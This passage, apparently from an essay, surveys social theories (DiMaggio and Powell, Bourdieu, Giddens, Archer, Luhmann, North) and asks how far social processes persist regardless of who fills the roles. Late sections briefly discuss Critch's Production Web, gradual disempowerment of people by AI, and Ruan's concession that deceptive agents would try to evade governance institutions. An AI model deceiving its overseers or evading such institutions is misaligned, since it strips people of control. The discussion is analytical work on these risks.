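In 1983 the American sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell returned to Weber's image in *The Iron Cage Revisited*. They agreed that organizations were still becoming more bureaucratic and more alike, but thought the main causes were now the state and the professions rather than competition and the need for efficiency. They called the process isomorphism, meaning that organizations in the same organizational field come to take the same form. An organizational field consists of the suppliers, customers, regulators and rivals that together make up a recognized area of activity, such as health care.

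DiMaggio and Powell described three kinds of pressure. Coercive pressure comes from the law and from organizations that others depend on, as when a government funds a hospital only if it uses a certain accounting system. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty, because managers who don't know what works tend to copy an organization that seems successful. Normative pressure comes from the professions. Managers who took the same degrees and belong to the same associations tend to agree on how to run an organization, and employers who recruit from the same schools hire nearly interchangeable staff.

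Each pressure has a different remedy. Repealing a law can remove coercion, and better evidence about what works can reduce copying. Reducing normative pressure may require recruiting people with different training. Normative pressure also makes a substitution test easy to misread, since a replacement with the same training may act like their predecessor even where the job allows other choices.

In Marx's example, an owner who keeps the old method loses money on every article, whereas in the institutional account, an organization that ignores accepted practice loses trust, and with it funding or staff, even if its own way of working is just as efficient. John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that this gives organizations a reason to adopt approved structures on paper while protecting their actual work from them. This practice, which they called decoupling, can make organizations look more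 alike than they are.

### Civil service reform in American cities

Also in 1983, Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker tested the theory on the spread of civil service rules among American cities between 1880 and 1935. Under the patronage system, elected politicians could hire and dismiss city workers for political reasons. Civil service rules were meant to replace this with procedures based on merit. Some states required their cities to adopt the rules and others let them decide, which allowed Tolbert and Zucker to compare adoption with and without coercion.

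Where the state required civil service rules, cities adopted them quickly. Elsewhere the rules spread gradually. Before 1915, a city's characteristics helped to predict whether it would adopt them, which suggests that cities were responding to their own problems. Later, these characteristics no longer predicted adoption. Tolbert and Zucker concluded that by then civil service rules had become the accepted way to run a city, and that cities adopted them to look properly governed.

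The result for the states with a requirement is easier to accept, though it mostly shows that cities obeyed the law. The conclusion about legitimacy relies on ruling out other explanations. If a city's measured characteristics stop predicting what it does, the cause may be the spread of a norm or something nobody measured.

Two later studies give reasons to take this possibility seriously. *Urban Armageddon or Politics as Usual?* followed 252 cities from 1900 to 1940 and used duration analysis, which estimates what speeds up or delays an event. When and where cities reformed depended largely on state factors, such as home rule and the state's own merit system, and on features of the city, including its size, region, share of foreign-born residents and way of electing officials. Much of this period falls after 1915, when local characteristics should have stopped mattering if Tolbert and Zucker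 were right. The samples and measures differ, so the finding doesn't refute their account, but it makes a general shift from local needs to a shared norm less convincing.

The other study, *Civil Service Adoption in America*, credits the political influence of city employees. It compares cities and states over time, accounts for the activity of municipal reformers, looks at where early firefighters' organizations formed, and describes cases in which employee groups got the rules enacted. City workers had reason to want protection from politicians who could dismiss them. Weber had already written that the average official wants a civil service law that secures his old age and makes him harder to remove. If employees pushed the rules through, a city could have adopted them without any wish to look modern.

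Cities rarely abolished civil service rules once they had them, which fits Weber's claim about permanence better than it fits any one account of adoption. Employees protected by the rules had a reason to defend them. From 1940, the federal government also required state and local governments to use merit systems for staff who administered certain welfare funds. The rules could therefore persist for reasons other than those that led cities to adopt them, much as work in a calling outlived the religion behind it.

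Studies of a single reform cannot show how strong these pressures are in general. *Structure! Agency! (and Other Quarrels)*, a meta-analysis by Pursey Heugens and Michel Lander (2009), combined the results of many studies. It found that coercive, mimetic and normative pressure all tended to make organizations more alike, but that the effects were modest. These effects are much weaker than the image of an iron cage implies, and they suggest that organizations under similar pressure still differ a good deal. Combining results does not remove the weaknesses of the original studies, however. If two firms adopt the same structure because they face the same problem, researchers can easily mistake this for copying.

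### Institutional logics and AI alignment

Later theorists tried to explain why organizations under pressure to conform still differ. The theory of institutional logics, which builds partly on Weber's ideas about values, holds that modern society contains several logics, or sets of assumptions about what counts as reasonable behaviour. The main ones are those of the family, the community, religion, the state, the market, the profession and the corporation. For instance, legitimacy comes from personal expertise in a profession and from share price in a market. Most organizations face more than one logic, and the conflicts between them give people some room to choose. A hospital manager, for example, can defend a decision by its cost or by medical standards.

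In *Structural transparency of societal AI alignment through Institutional Logics*, Sarkar and Faik (2026) apply this theory to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on the values people intend. They argue that technical work on alignment usually starts from the values of individuals and neglects the organizations that decide which values go into a system. A developer has to choose who rates a model's answers, whether another AI system should do some of the rating, and how to settle disagreements. Sarkar and Faik want analysts to identify the institutional logics behind these choices.

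The framework has five parts. An analyst first identifies the main logics, then asks whether a secondary one guides decisions or only supplies attractive language. Next, the analyst considers how the system might disturb other fields. A university where professors control the curriculum, for example, is better placed to keep market thinking out of its teaching. The analyst then examines how the organization responds to outside pressure, and finally uses a table that links each logic to typical risks and harms.

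Sarkar and Faik illustrate this with an invented case in which a public university buys an AI tutoring system from a company. The company trained it on past student support records and still controls the main training decisions. The university calls the system a complement to human tutors, but its planning documents mention savings on graduate student labour, and the graduate students' association objects. Sarkar and Faik conclude that market and professional logics both genuinely guide the deployment. They expect faculty members on the oversight committee to help protect teaching standards, but find nothing that protects the graduate students' jobs or their rights over the data.

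The example shows how to use the framework but does not test it, and Sarkar and Faik leave real cases to future work. It also shows how much depends on the analyst's judgement. They treat the length of the contract as evidence that the combination of logics will last, but it shows only that the purchase will last, and the university might still put savings ahead of teaching. The planning documents could support the opposite conclusion, that the university is using professional language to hide a decision about costs. And because the table already links market logic to insecure work, an analyst who finds market logic will tend to find that harm too. A proper test would have several analysts independently classify the same real deployments, and then check whether universities that bought similar systems under different logics later treated their tutors differently.

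## Structuralism and the theories that put people back in

According to the theory of institutional logics, a hospital manager has some room to choose because she faces conflicting expectations. The French structuralists of the 1950s and 1960s thought such choices explained very little. They studied the relations between positions in a society and believed they could leave out the people who happened to fill them.

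Suppose that a secondary school sorts its pupils by social class. Most children of professionals go on to university, and most children of manual workers leave for manual jobs. Over thirty years every teacher retires and the school has five new heads, but the proportions hardly change. The theorists in this section disagree about what would keep the sorting going.

### The case for leaving people out

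The structuralists built on Émile Durkheim, one of the founders of French sociology. In *The Rules of Sociological Method* (1895), he defined social facts as ways of acting, thinking and feeling that exist outside the individual and constrain him. For example, no law makes a Frenchman speak French to his neighbours, but he will fail if he tries to do otherwise. A manufacturer may use the previous century's methods, but he will ruin himself, like Marx's owner who keeps the old method.

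Durkheim's best-known evidence is in *Suicide* (1897). A country's suicide rate changed little from year to year, while the rates of different countries stayed far apart. Different people die by suicide each year, so Durkheim looked for the cause in something that outlasts them, such as how closely a religion or a family binds its members.

The steadiness of the suicide rate proves less than Durkheim thought. If each of several million people has a small, independent chance of doing something, the yearly total will also be steady. The differences between groups are better evidence, but they depend on how officials recorded deaths. Durkheim reported that Protestants killed themselves more often than Catholics. In a 1996 study of Dutch records, Frans van Poppel and Lincoln Day found that the gap disappeared once they allowed for Catholic deaths that officials had recorded as sudden or unexplained,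 so the officials had affected what Durkheim treated as a social fact.

Durkheim later traced even the basic categories of thought to society. As Casanova describes the argument, these categories are valid for everyone because they carry society's moral authority. At the school, a teacher's idea of an intelligent answer would then itself be a social fact, which she acquired from others and now applies to her pupils.

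The anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss took his method from linguistics, in which a sound matters because it differs from other sounds. In a 1945 essay he applied it to four family ties, between husband and wife, brother and sister, father and son, and a boy and his mother's brother. In the Trobriand Islands, husbands and wives were tender and fathers were relaxed with their sons, but brothers and sisters lived under a strict taboo and uncles were at odds with their nephews. Among the Cherkess of the Caucasus, all four ties were reversed. Lévi-Strauss claimed that in each generation one tie is warm and the other is distant, whichever is which, so someone who knows one can infer the other. Similarly, at the school, the subject that marks out the best pupils could change from Latin to mathematics while the ranking stayed the same.

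Lévi-Strauss thought such patterns came from the unconscious workings of the human mind. That might explain why similar patterns recur in distant places, but it does not explain what restores a pattern after a disturbance, as Critch's idea of a control loop requires.

The Marxist philosopher Louis Althusser made the strongest claim. In *Reading Capital* (1965) he argued that the relations of production fix places and functions, and that people are only the bearers of these functions. In a 1970 essay on ideology he applied this to schools, which he thought taught the children of each class the skills and attitudes that their future jobs would need. He apologized to teachers who tried to turn their lessons against the system, and called them heroes of a kind. But he thought they were rare, and that most teachers, including devoted ones who used the newest methods, helped keep the system going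 without suspecting it.

This would explain why the sorting continues whoever teaches, but Althusser offered little evidence for it. Describing what schools do for capitalism doesn't show how they come to do it. The theory is also hard to test if a lazy teacher and an inspired one both count as supporting the system. And if people are only bearers, it is unclear how the heroic teachers could exist.

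### Giddens and the rules that people keep in use

The British sociologist Anthony Giddens, in *The Constitution of Society* (1984), agreed that people draw on structure whenever they act, but argued that it exists only in their actions and memories. By structure he meant rules and resources, and his theory of structuration describes how people renew these by using them. For example, people renew the grammar of a language by speaking it, usually without meaning to.

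A teacher who marks an essay needs a grading scale that parents and employers take seriously. They take it seriously because thousands of teachers have used it, and she gives them another reason to when she uses it again. Giddens called this the duality of structure, because structure makes the action possible and also results from it. Van Langenhove supports this view and argues that morality links structure to agency. The teacher may dislike the scale and still use it because she thinks she owes her pupils a fair mark.

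Giddens took much of his evidence on schools from Paul Willis's *Learning to Labour* (1977), a study of twelve working-class boys in the English Midlands. The boys mocked their teachers and despised pupils who obeyed. They saw that qualifications would do little for most people like them, and the joking and solidarity with which they resisted school prepared them for the factory floor, where they went willingly. They knew what they were doing, but they helped reproduce a class system they had not set out to support. Willis thus supplied a mechanism that Althusser had left out. Because he studied only twelve boys, chosen because they rebelled, his book can show how sorting by class may happen, but not how much of it happens this way.

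In an earlier book, *Central Problems in Social Theory* (1979), Giddens described a loop in which poverty leads to poor schooling, poor schooling to bad jobs, and bad jobs to poverty in the next generation. Such a loop can run without anyone monitoring it. Sometimes one step, such as an examination for entry to secondary school, controls much of the rest. A ministry of education may study the loop and use what it learns to intervene. Unlike a thermostat, people in a social process can sometimes find out how the process works and decide to act differently.

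According to Giddens, the sorting would stop if enough people acted differently. But if only one teacher refuses to give marks, she mostly harms her own pupils, because universities still ask for marks.

### Archer and the order of events

Margaret Archer, another British sociologist, thought Giddens had joined people and structure so closely that nobody could ask how one affected the other. One of her examples was the Cuban literacy campaign after the revolution, in which people who could read taught those who could not. How quickly illiteracy fell depended on how many people could read at the start. The teachers and learners had not chosen that number and could change it only over time. Some structures result from what earlier people did and constrain people now whether or not anyone keeps them in use.

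In *Realist Social Theory* (1995), Archer therefore separated structure and agency in time. Earlier generations leave behind a distribution of wealth, offices and rules, which gives people different interests and different means of pursuing them. People then bargain, fight or cooperate within these conditions. Their actions reproduce or change the structure, which sets the conditions for the next round. Casanova quotes her point that structure "pre-dates the action(s) leading to its reproduction or transformation".

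Archer had already used this approach in her 1979 history of schooling in England, Denmark, France and Russia. Churches had once controlled education in all four countries. In France and Russia, the churches' opponents took control through the state, which produced centralized systems. In England and Denmark, rival groups founded their own schools, which the state later joined into a looser system. After that, a French reformer usually had to win over the central government, while an English one could begin with a single school or local authority. Teachers at the invented school who wanted to teach all abilities together would therefore have a better chance in the English system than equally determined teachers in the French one. How agent-agnostic the sorting is would then depend partly on what earlier reformers had done.

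Casanova objects that Archer has given up on a theory of how agents and structures are related and left researchers to work it out case by case. He grants that this approach is useful to them. It is useful for testing whether a process is agent-agnostic, because one can describe the rules and resources beforehand, follow what particular people did, and compare the result with the starting point. Deciding when the study should start is harder, because a streaming policy that teachers fought over last year counts as interaction if the study begins before the fight and as structure if it begins afterwards.

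### Bourdieu and the fit between habits and field

Pierre Bourdieu, a French sociologist, explained stability by a match between people's habits and their surroundings. He called these habits the habitus, which consists of lasting tastes, ways of speaking and expectations that people acquire while growing up and follow without much thought. He called the surroundings fields, which are arenas, such as education or art, where people compete for something they all value. A person's position in a field depends on their capital, which includes money and what Bourdieu called cultural capital, such as familiarity with books and an educated way of talking.

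In *Reproduction* (1970), Bourdieu and Jean-Claude Passeron applied this approach to schools. Children of educated parents arrive with a manner that teachers reward and mistake for talent. Most teachers did well at school themselves, and they recognize their own habits in these pupils. Working-class children have seen few people like themselves succeed, so many expect little and leave before they can fail an examination. Schools can therefore sort pupils by class without anyone intending it.

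The match can also counteract disturbances. If the school replaced its written examination with interviews to help poorer pupils, the children of professionals would probably adapt first, since they are used to talking with educated adults.

But habits change slowly, and they stop fitting a field that changes faster than the people in it. Bourdieu used this idea in *Homo Academicus* (1984) to explain part of the French revolt of May 1968. Universities had grown so quickly that degrees lost value, and students and junior lecturers found that the careers they had learned to expect no longer existed.

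Frère and Jaster (2024), in *Rethinking Critical Sociology, Transcending the Transcendental*, argue that Bourdieu's approach exposed domination but took away actors' power and treated sociologists as the ones who could see what was going on. This criticism has some merit. If a good match explains the obedient pupil and a poor match explains the rebel, habitus can explain any pupil after the event. A better test would be a prediction made in advance, for example that teachers from working-class families will give the same essays different marks than teachers from professional families, under the same marking rules.

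### Incumbents, challengers and Critch's formula

Critch connects his idea to this tradition through the concept of a field, citing John Levi Martin's "What Is Field Theory?" (2003) and Neil Fligstein and Doug McAdam's *A Theory of Fields* (2012). *The ›Field‹ of Field Theories* treats these as two separate approaches, alongside those of Bourdieu and the psychologist Kurt Lewin, and warns that readers often don't understand the differences.

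Martin compares social fields to magnetic ones. Iron filings line up according to where they lie, and field theory similarly explains what people do by their position relative to others. Martin (2016), in *Field Theory and Self-Organization*, describes this conception as one of "free and largely interchangeable units", which is very close to Critch's agent-agnosticism. But Martin's 2003 article includes the condition that the units must have some property that makes them respond to the field, as iron responds to a magnet and copper does not. A pupil who doesn't care about marks, for example, will not respond to a field organized around them. Units are therefore interchangeable only if they are alike in this respect.

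Fligstein and McAdam pay more attention to conflict in *Toward a General Theory of Strategic Action Fields* (2011). They define a field as a social order in which people or organizations watch one another and broadly agree on what is at stake, who holds power and which tactics are acceptable. Fields can contain smaller fields, as a firm contains divisions and a division contains offices. Incumbents have the most influence, and the rules tend to favour them. Challengers have less influence and can usually describe a different arrangement, but they mostly conform and wait for an opportunity. Many fields also have governance units, such as the bodies that accredit American colleges, and Fligstein and McAdam expect these units to side with the incumbents. Goldstone and Useem (2012), commenting on the theory, say that governance units are "not levers for change" and compare them to oil that reduces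 friction.

Fligstein and McAdam criticize the concept of institutional logics because it implies too much agreement. Incumbents and challengers may share the same rules and still interpret the same event differently. Fligstein and McAdam treat settlement, in which everyone accepts the positions and rules well enough to carry on, as a matter of degree. A crisis can reopen everything, including the purpose of the field. The outcome then depends partly on social skill, the ability to read people and situations and to present a course of action so that others join in.

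In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch sums up the connection by saying that "mechanisms cause fields, and fields cause RAAPs". He is referring to mechanism design, a branch of economics concerned with designing rules so that participants pursuing their own interests produce a desired result. This fits the invented school quite well. If universities admit students by examination results, schools compete for pupils who will do well, parents compete for places at those schools, and the sorting continues no matter who teaches.

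But a field can change before the rules do. The United States has about 2,500 four-year colleges, which don't normally form one field because each compares itself with a smaller group. Fligstein and McAdam suggest that if Congress considered a bill to change the tax status of every college, the colleges would probably unite against it, and this conflict would create a new field before any law had passed. Incumbents also help to write the rules, so the field influences the mechanism too. Someone who designs a safer mechanism will usually have to defeat or persuade the people who benefit from the existing one.

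Robust processes also come mainly from settled fields. While a field is in crisis, the result may depend on which side has the better organizers, and Critch's formula leaves them out. But his own restaurant example has a role for them, since somebody has to talk the walkers out of going, which Fligstein and McAdam would call a use of social skill.

Critch could reply that Fligstein and McAdam assume social skill varies across the whole population, perhaps along a normal curve. If so, a large field will always contain some skilled challengers, and losing any one of them will make little difference. But a single person's skill matters more in a field of five companies or in one school.

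It is still unclear how much fields depend on such contests. *Field Theories and the Move Toward the Market in US Academic Science* (2014) compares the theory with an existing history of how American university science became more commercial. It finds the general framework useful, but the case does not neatly fit the story of incumbents and challengers fighting over whose idea of the field should dominate.

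### Is "agency" an empty label?

Giddens, Archer and Bourdieu all wanted to give people a part in the explanation, a part sociologists often call agency. Axel van den Berg and Emre Amasyalı criticize the term in two chapters of *The Future of Agency* (2025), edited by Harry Dahms. One chapter covers the reasons sociologists give for using the term, and the other covers how they use it in the literature. Martin summarizes their case as saying that appeals to agency do little in practice to improve sociological understanding.

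If a new head teacher ends streaming at a school and the gap between classes narrows, a researcher who adds that the head teacher "exercised agency" has told us nothing new. Definitions don't help much. The encyclopedia entry *Agency* (Vorhölter, 2024) gives the broad anthropological definition as the "socio-culturally mediated capacity to act", which would cover almost everything people do.

Martin (2025), in *Agency Between Freedom/Action and Determinism/Structure*, finds the criticism persuasive, "though not yet definitive". He objects that van den Berg and Amasyalı treat determinism as a stable idea, when it is just as paradoxical as agency and nobody can discard one and keep the other. In the school example, saying that structure determines the sorting means that no teacher who might realistically have taken the job would have changed it, which is already a claim about what teachers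 can do.

In *Curiously Footnoted Conceptualizations of Agency*, Steven Hitlin (2025) replies that the critics neglected social psychology, which can make the concept of agency more precise by treating it in terms of probabilities. For example, researchers could ask whether pupils who believe they control their own future are more likely to reach university than classmates with the same marks and background. Bourdieu would answer that children learn this belief at home, so the study would also have to find out where it came from.

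AI researchers have a similar problem with the word "agency". In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle draw on anthropology and sociology to argue against treating agency purely as a property of an individual system.

Under the substitution test's narrower definition of agency, a teacher has agency over the sorting of pupils to the extent that replacing her would change it. This leaves out much of what Giddens meant by agency, such as the informed choices of Willis's boys, which did not change where boys like them ended up. But the definition can be checked against evidence, and under it a teacher can have a good deal of influence over one pupil's life and almost none over the proportions in which pupils are sorted.

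### Replacing people who carry the structure

In Weber's bureaucracy, a successor can take over because the files and rules preserve what the last official knew. If Bourdieu is right, part of the school's sorting depends on what teachers notice, whom they encourage and what they take for cleverness, none of which is in the files. Even if the school abolished streaming, its teachers would still tend to pick out the same children.

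For the same reason, it matters who the next teachers are. Newcomers from the usual training colleges would bring the same habits. Teachers who grew up in another country, or who had never done well at school, would work under the same examination and admission rules but without the habits. Those rules could be enough to keep most of the sorting going. Only a staff of such teachers would show how much the habits had contributed to the sorting.

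The speed of replacement matters too. If one teacher leaves each year, the newcomer can learn how the school does things from the colleagues who remain. If they all leave in the same summer, nobody is left to pass on the practices that were never written down. The sorting could therefore survive a complete change of staff spread over thirty years, but not one made in a single summer.

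## Luhmann's society made of communications

The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann (1927–1998) argued in *Social Systems* (1984) and many later books that society consists only of communications, and that people belong to its surroundings. Giddens, Archer and Bourdieu disagreed about how people and structures affect each other, but all three counted people as part of society.

Luhmann was reacting to the American sociologist Talcott Parsons, with whom he had studied. Parsons thought a society must do four things to survive. It has to obtain resources (adaptation), set and pursue common goals (goal attainment), hold its members together and settle their disputes (integration), and pass on its basic values (latency, or pattern maintenance). The economy mainly provides resources, for example, while government pursues goals. Parsons thought shared values guide a society's norms, norms guide its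 politics, and politics guides its economy.

Neri and Cordeiro (2025) point out in *Reimagining Sociality in the Digital Age* that this view heavily stresses stability and integration. It also explains institutions by the functions they serve, a kind of explanation that philosophers still dispute. Luhmann agreed that modern society divides into systems with different functions, but he didn't think that shared values held them together or that any one system guided the rest.

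### Communications without people

*Unlocking Luhmann* (Baraldi, Corsi and Esposito 2021), a glossary of Luhmann's concepts, explains communication with the example of someone who says that it is raining. The rain is the information. Saying so is the utterance, and she may have said it because she would rather stay at home. Communication happens when a listener distinguishes the information from the utterance. He can still reply even if he misjudges her reasons. A rumbling stomach can also be informative, but it is not communication, because nobody takes the noise for an utterance.

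Each communication is over as soon as it happens, so a social system lasts only if new communications refer back to earlier ones, as a payment does to an invoice or an appeal to a judgment. Luhmann called this self-production autopoiesis, a term the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela had coined for the way living cells make their own components. Because others can respond only to what someone has said or done, not to their thoughts, Luhmann placed people outside society, though he accepted that communication could not happen without them.

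Maturana objected that communications presuppose people who communicate. The objection is strong, because molecules in a cell react with one another, but an invoice has no effect until somebody reads it. Luhmann can show that earlier communications limit what anyone can sensibly say next, but this is weaker than the claim that communications produce one another.

### Codes, closure and coupling

In Luhmann's account, the economy, law, science and politics are function systems, and each has its own code, a pair of opposed values. Law uses legal and illegal, and science uses true and untrue. The economy's code is owning or not owning, which becomes paying or not paying once people use money. The code of politics is being in government or in opposition.

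Each system has what Luhmann called programs, such as statutes in law and theories in science, to determine which value of its code applies in a given case. Programs can change completely while the code stays the same. A country can rewrite its whole criminal law, and its courts will still sort acts into legal and illegal.

Luhmann called these systems operationally closed. For example, only a legal decision can make something legal, and a theory's beauty does not make it true. But closed systems still affect one another through lasting links, which he called structural couplings. Taxes link politics to the economy, contracts link the economy to law, and language links communication to human minds. An event in one system can "irritate" another, prompting a reaction that follows the second system's own code.

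### One leak in four systems

Suppose a factory leaks solvent into a river and the fish die. In *Ecological Communication* (1986), Luhmann argued that dead fish have no effect on society until someone communicates about them. Each social system then interprets the leak in its own way.

| System | Code | What the leak becomes | What may follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Payment or non-payment | A clean-up bill and a dearer insurance policy | Managers compare the cost of a new valve with the cost of another leak |
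| Law | Legal or illegal | A lawsuit over whether the company broke its permit | The losing side appeals |
| Science | True or untrue | A finding about whether the solvent killed the fish | Another team repeats the measurements |
| Politics | Government or opposition | A campaign issue | The opposition promises more inspections |

Neri and Cordeiro describe a real event of this kind. In May 2020 a video of a Minneapolis police officer murdering George Floyd was at once legal evidence, a news story and a reason to protest.

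The table also shows why no system can steer another directly. Suppose the court fines the company €200,000 for a leak, a new valve costs €1 million, and the company expects one leak over the valve's lifetime. The court has ruled the leak illegal, but paying another fine is cheaper than preventing another leak. Similarly, a paper which concludes that the solvent probably killed the fish doesn't decide the lawsuit, because a judge applies the law's standard of proof and may reject improperly collected samples. Winning an election on the issue doesn't affect whether the paper's conclusion is true.

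Parliament could raise the fine to €2 million, which would make the valve worth buying. This would influence the company through its costs, but the company would still choose its response, and it might buy the valve or close the plant. If parliament can set the fine as high as it likes, this indirect influence can be very strong. The Factory Acts changed what mill owners did once the British Parliament closed the loopholes, so Luhmann's claim shouldn't be taken to mean that regulation fails.

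Luhmann also thought that systems could react too much. A court order to close the factory might bankrupt its suppliers, and the job losses might then bring down the government. Baraldi and colleagues write that society as a whole cannot regulate these chains of reactions, because each system responds only in its own way and none represents all the others.

### A process with no destination

Luhmann's theory is the most agent-agnostic that social scientists have proposed. Althusser still treated people as bearers of the system's functions, but in Luhmann's theory communications create even the actors, by treating some communications as the acts of a person or a company. Gunther Teubner, a legal scholar who draws on Luhmann, writes in *Rights of Non-humans?* (2007) that a collective actor is "not a group of people but a series of messages".

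Luhmann's theory passes the substitution test easily, partly because it describes outcomes so broadly. If the company, the court and the laboratory replaced all their staff, the leak would still become a cost, a lawsuit and a finding. A different judge might decide for the villagers instead of the company, and the villagers could then get clean water, but in the theory both decisions count simply as legal communications.

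In Critch's Production Web, competition pushes the world towards faster production and fewer people. Luhmann's systems have no such direction. He explained change by evolution, in which some variations survive and others don't, without anyone controlling the result. In law, the variation comes from disputes. A villager might demand compensation for losing the pleasure of a clean river, which no court had ever granted. If a judge accepted the claim, lawyers would cite the case in later disputes, and the law would have changed in a way no legislator had planned.

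Luhmann's theory therefore can't support a forecast like Critch's that software will replace managers. If Critch's forecast fails, one can ask what was wrong with his account of competition, but Luhmann's theory gives no forecast definite enough to fail in this way. Critch also hopes that better-designed mechanisms will prevent unsafe processes, whereas Luhmann would expect any new rule to set off reactions that its designers couldn't control.

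But Luhmann's idea of coupling does help explain one part of the Production Web. When the companies in version 1a give up ordinary money, they weaken the taxes and contracts that linked production to politics and law. The theory of gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence step by step as AI replaces them, also treats the economy, culture and the state as connected systems. Because Luhmann places people in society's environment, they have no special protection in his theory. A society can keep communicating while it ruins the environment it depends on, including its rivers and people.

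### Can machines communicate?

If society consists of communications, it matters whether a machine can take part in them. Teubner reports that Luhmann thought artificial intelligence manipulated symbols without forming meaning. Later systems theorists have been more willing to include machines. In *Who Qualifies for Communication?*, the sociologist Dirk Baecker argues that modern society excluded spirits, animals and plants from communication, and that it must now reconsider its belief that only humans qualify.

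Teubner sees no compelling reason to limit action to humans and organizations. He argues that when people can't tell what will make a thing behave a certain way, they can treat it as a person, see how it responds and adjust. The thing doesn't need to have a mind. In 1522 a church court in Autun summoned rats for eating the barley crop, and the rats won because the court couldn't decide when they had to appear.

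His more recent evidence comes from contract law. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law for American states, provides that two programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware" of what they did. So machines can fill a role that once seemed to need two human minds. But this raises the question of who is liable for mistakes. Some lawyers would make the owner strictly liable for a program's errors, some would treat the errors as accidents for which nobody is liable, and others would hold a program to a normal standard of competence, much as the law expects reasonable care from an employee. German courts have decided that a firm must honour a contract if its software miscalculated, but can withdraw if the error occurred in transmission. In *Digitale Rechtssubjekte?* (2018), Teubner proposes fitting the legal status of software agents to their role and the risks they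 pose, without making them full legal persons.

Elena Esposito, who co-wrote the glossary, takes a different approach in her work on "artificial communication", to which *A Sociological Eye on AI* (Solaroli and Garzonio, 2026) traces much recent sociology of generative AI. She treats algorithms as partners in communication because they can use the data people have left behind to adjust to what users expect. A program doesn't need to think for this to work, since the user can do the understanding. It is less clear whether this account covers two programs exchanging messages that nobody reads. If a buying program treats a selling program's claims as sales talk, it is arguably distinguishing information from utterance, as Luhmann's definition of communication requires.

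Solaroli and Garzonio also quote Matteo Pasquinelli and colleagues, who call generative AI "an excellent example of an operationally closed autopoietic system". This seems overstated. A language model produces each word from the words before it, but people usually supply the prompts, and a company decides what to train it on. The description fits a single answer better than it fits the whole system.

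Ruan (2026), in *Governance by Design*, goes back to Parsons and uses his four functions to plan institutions for AI agents that meet on the open internet. Ruan chose Parsons over Luhmann because Luhmann's theory doesn't specify how an agent answers to the person it acts for. Dividing each function into four gives 16 institutions, and dividing each of these into four gives 64 items to check. In OpenClaw, an open network of agents that share skills through a public registry, Ruan found at most 19 percent of the items in place.

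This score measures how far OpenClaw is from Parsons's list, but it doesn't show that agents would behave better if someone supplied the missing institutions. Ruan concedes that deceptive agents would try to get around them, and describes the scheme as a design specification rather than a prediction of behaviour. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), also by Ruan, adds a separation of powers, in which different bodies write the rules, carry out the work and judge the results. Its only illustration is a design for settling cross-border payments, which uses the blockchain and token of the NetX Foundation, where Ruan works. Neither preprint compares agents under these institutions with similar agents without them, so the proposals are best read as things to try.

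### What Luhmann leaves out

The philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who debated with Luhmann from the early 1970s, thought the theory left no position from which to criticize society. Suppose the villagers hold a meeting and argue that nobody should have to live beside a poisoned river. For Habermas, people who reason together in ordinary language can judge society as a whole, and law can make their conclusions binding on companies and officials. For Luhmann, the meeting is one more communication that each system processes in its own way. Luhmann accepted this consequence, and wrote in his foreword to the glossary that nobody can describe society from an uncontroversial position within it.

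Habermas is right that the villagers need a standard for calling all four responses inadequate, and Luhmann doesn't give them one. But this doesn't make Luhmann's description false. It could even help the villagers by showing them that a moral appeal is likely to have little effect until they turn it into a lawsuit, a cost or a threat to the government's majority. *Beyond Ecological Crisis* warns against mistaking Luhmann's detached tone for indifference to environmental problems.

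The charge that no evidence could count against the theory is harder to answer. If a judge takes a bribe from the company, the economy may seem to have steered the law, but a follower of Luhmann can reply that the bribe was a payment and the verdict a legal decision, so both systems remained closed. If a company repairs its valve out of respect for the law, although the fine was trivial, the follower can say that a company is an organization, which can use more than one code. Luhmann thought sociology needed a new way of dealing with what it already knew more than it needed new data. His theory can still suggest good questions, but to test it, a researcher would have to decide beforehand which results would show that a system was not closed.

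Luhmann does discuss power and conflict, though critics also accuse him of ignoring them. He treats power as the medium of politics, much as money is the medium of the economy, and he thought conflicts could grow until they absorbed the resources of the system around them. But he says much less about what makes one side stronger than the other. The company can commission three expert reports and appeal twice, while the villagers may not be able to afford a lawyer. Luhmann can explain why the company cannot simply pay for a verdict, but to explain why it might win anyway, we would have to ask who owns what, as Marx and Bourdieu do.

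## Institutional economics and the rules of the game

Institutional economics studies how rules shape trade and production, and its central questions include who owns what and who can enforce it. Its best-known theorist, the American economic historian Douglass North, wanted to know why rules that make a country poor can last for centuries.

North (1991), in *Institutions*, defines institutions as the "humanly devised constraints" on how people deal with one another, including laws and property rights as well as customs, taboos and codes of conduct. North later counted a rule's enforcement as part of the institution. If institutions are the rules of a game, organizations such as firms, trade unions and political parties are the players. Either can change without the other, as when a football club replaces its whole squad under the same offside rule, or the league changes that rule while the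 squads stay the same.

Rules matter because dealing with other people involves transaction costs, which are the costs of measuring what one is getting and enforcing the agreement. John Wallis and North estimated that the transaction costs that pass through markets, such as those of banking and insurance, grew from 25 percent of American national product in 1870 to 45 percent in 1970.

North uses the suq, the bazaar of North Africa and the Middle East, as an example of rules that keep people behaving the same way. Nobody publishes prices, and weights and measures vary, so a trader makes money by knowing more than the person he is trading with. He therefore invests in haggling, which makes him richer but leaves the rules unchanged. A merchant at a medieval European fair gained from haggling well, but he could also gain by setting up a merchants' court or paying a prince to protect his goods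 from robbers. Such investments gradually changed the rules. If new people took over every stall in the suq, they would soon haggle as the old traders did.

In *Institutions and Credible Commitment*, North gives the example of piracy. If piracy pays best, organizations will invest in becoming better pirates and will want to keep the rules that make piracy pay. Bad rules can also last because many institutions have increasing returns, meaning that they become more useful to each person as more people use them. Drafting the United States Constitution took great effort in 1787, and since then lawyers and firms have learned to work with it and written contracts that assume it. A replacement would have to be a good deal better to be worth the trouble. People also judge rules by beliefs they grew up with, and they may never experience an event that forces them to change their minds.

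North's historical evidence is the contrast between the former English and Spanish colonies. After independence, Latin American countries adopted constitutions inspired by that of the United States, but their attempts at federalism and decentralization all failed, and one country after another went back to centralized bureaucratic rule. North concludes that older habits and organizations outlasted the new laws. The contrast is suggestive at most, since the colonies differed in more than their rules. The economic historians Stanley Engerman and Kenneth Sokoloff traced much of the divergence to sugar, silver and large native populations, which let a small elite take most of the wealth from the start. North could not say when a country's path reverses, as Spain's eventually did.

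### Who decides inside a firm

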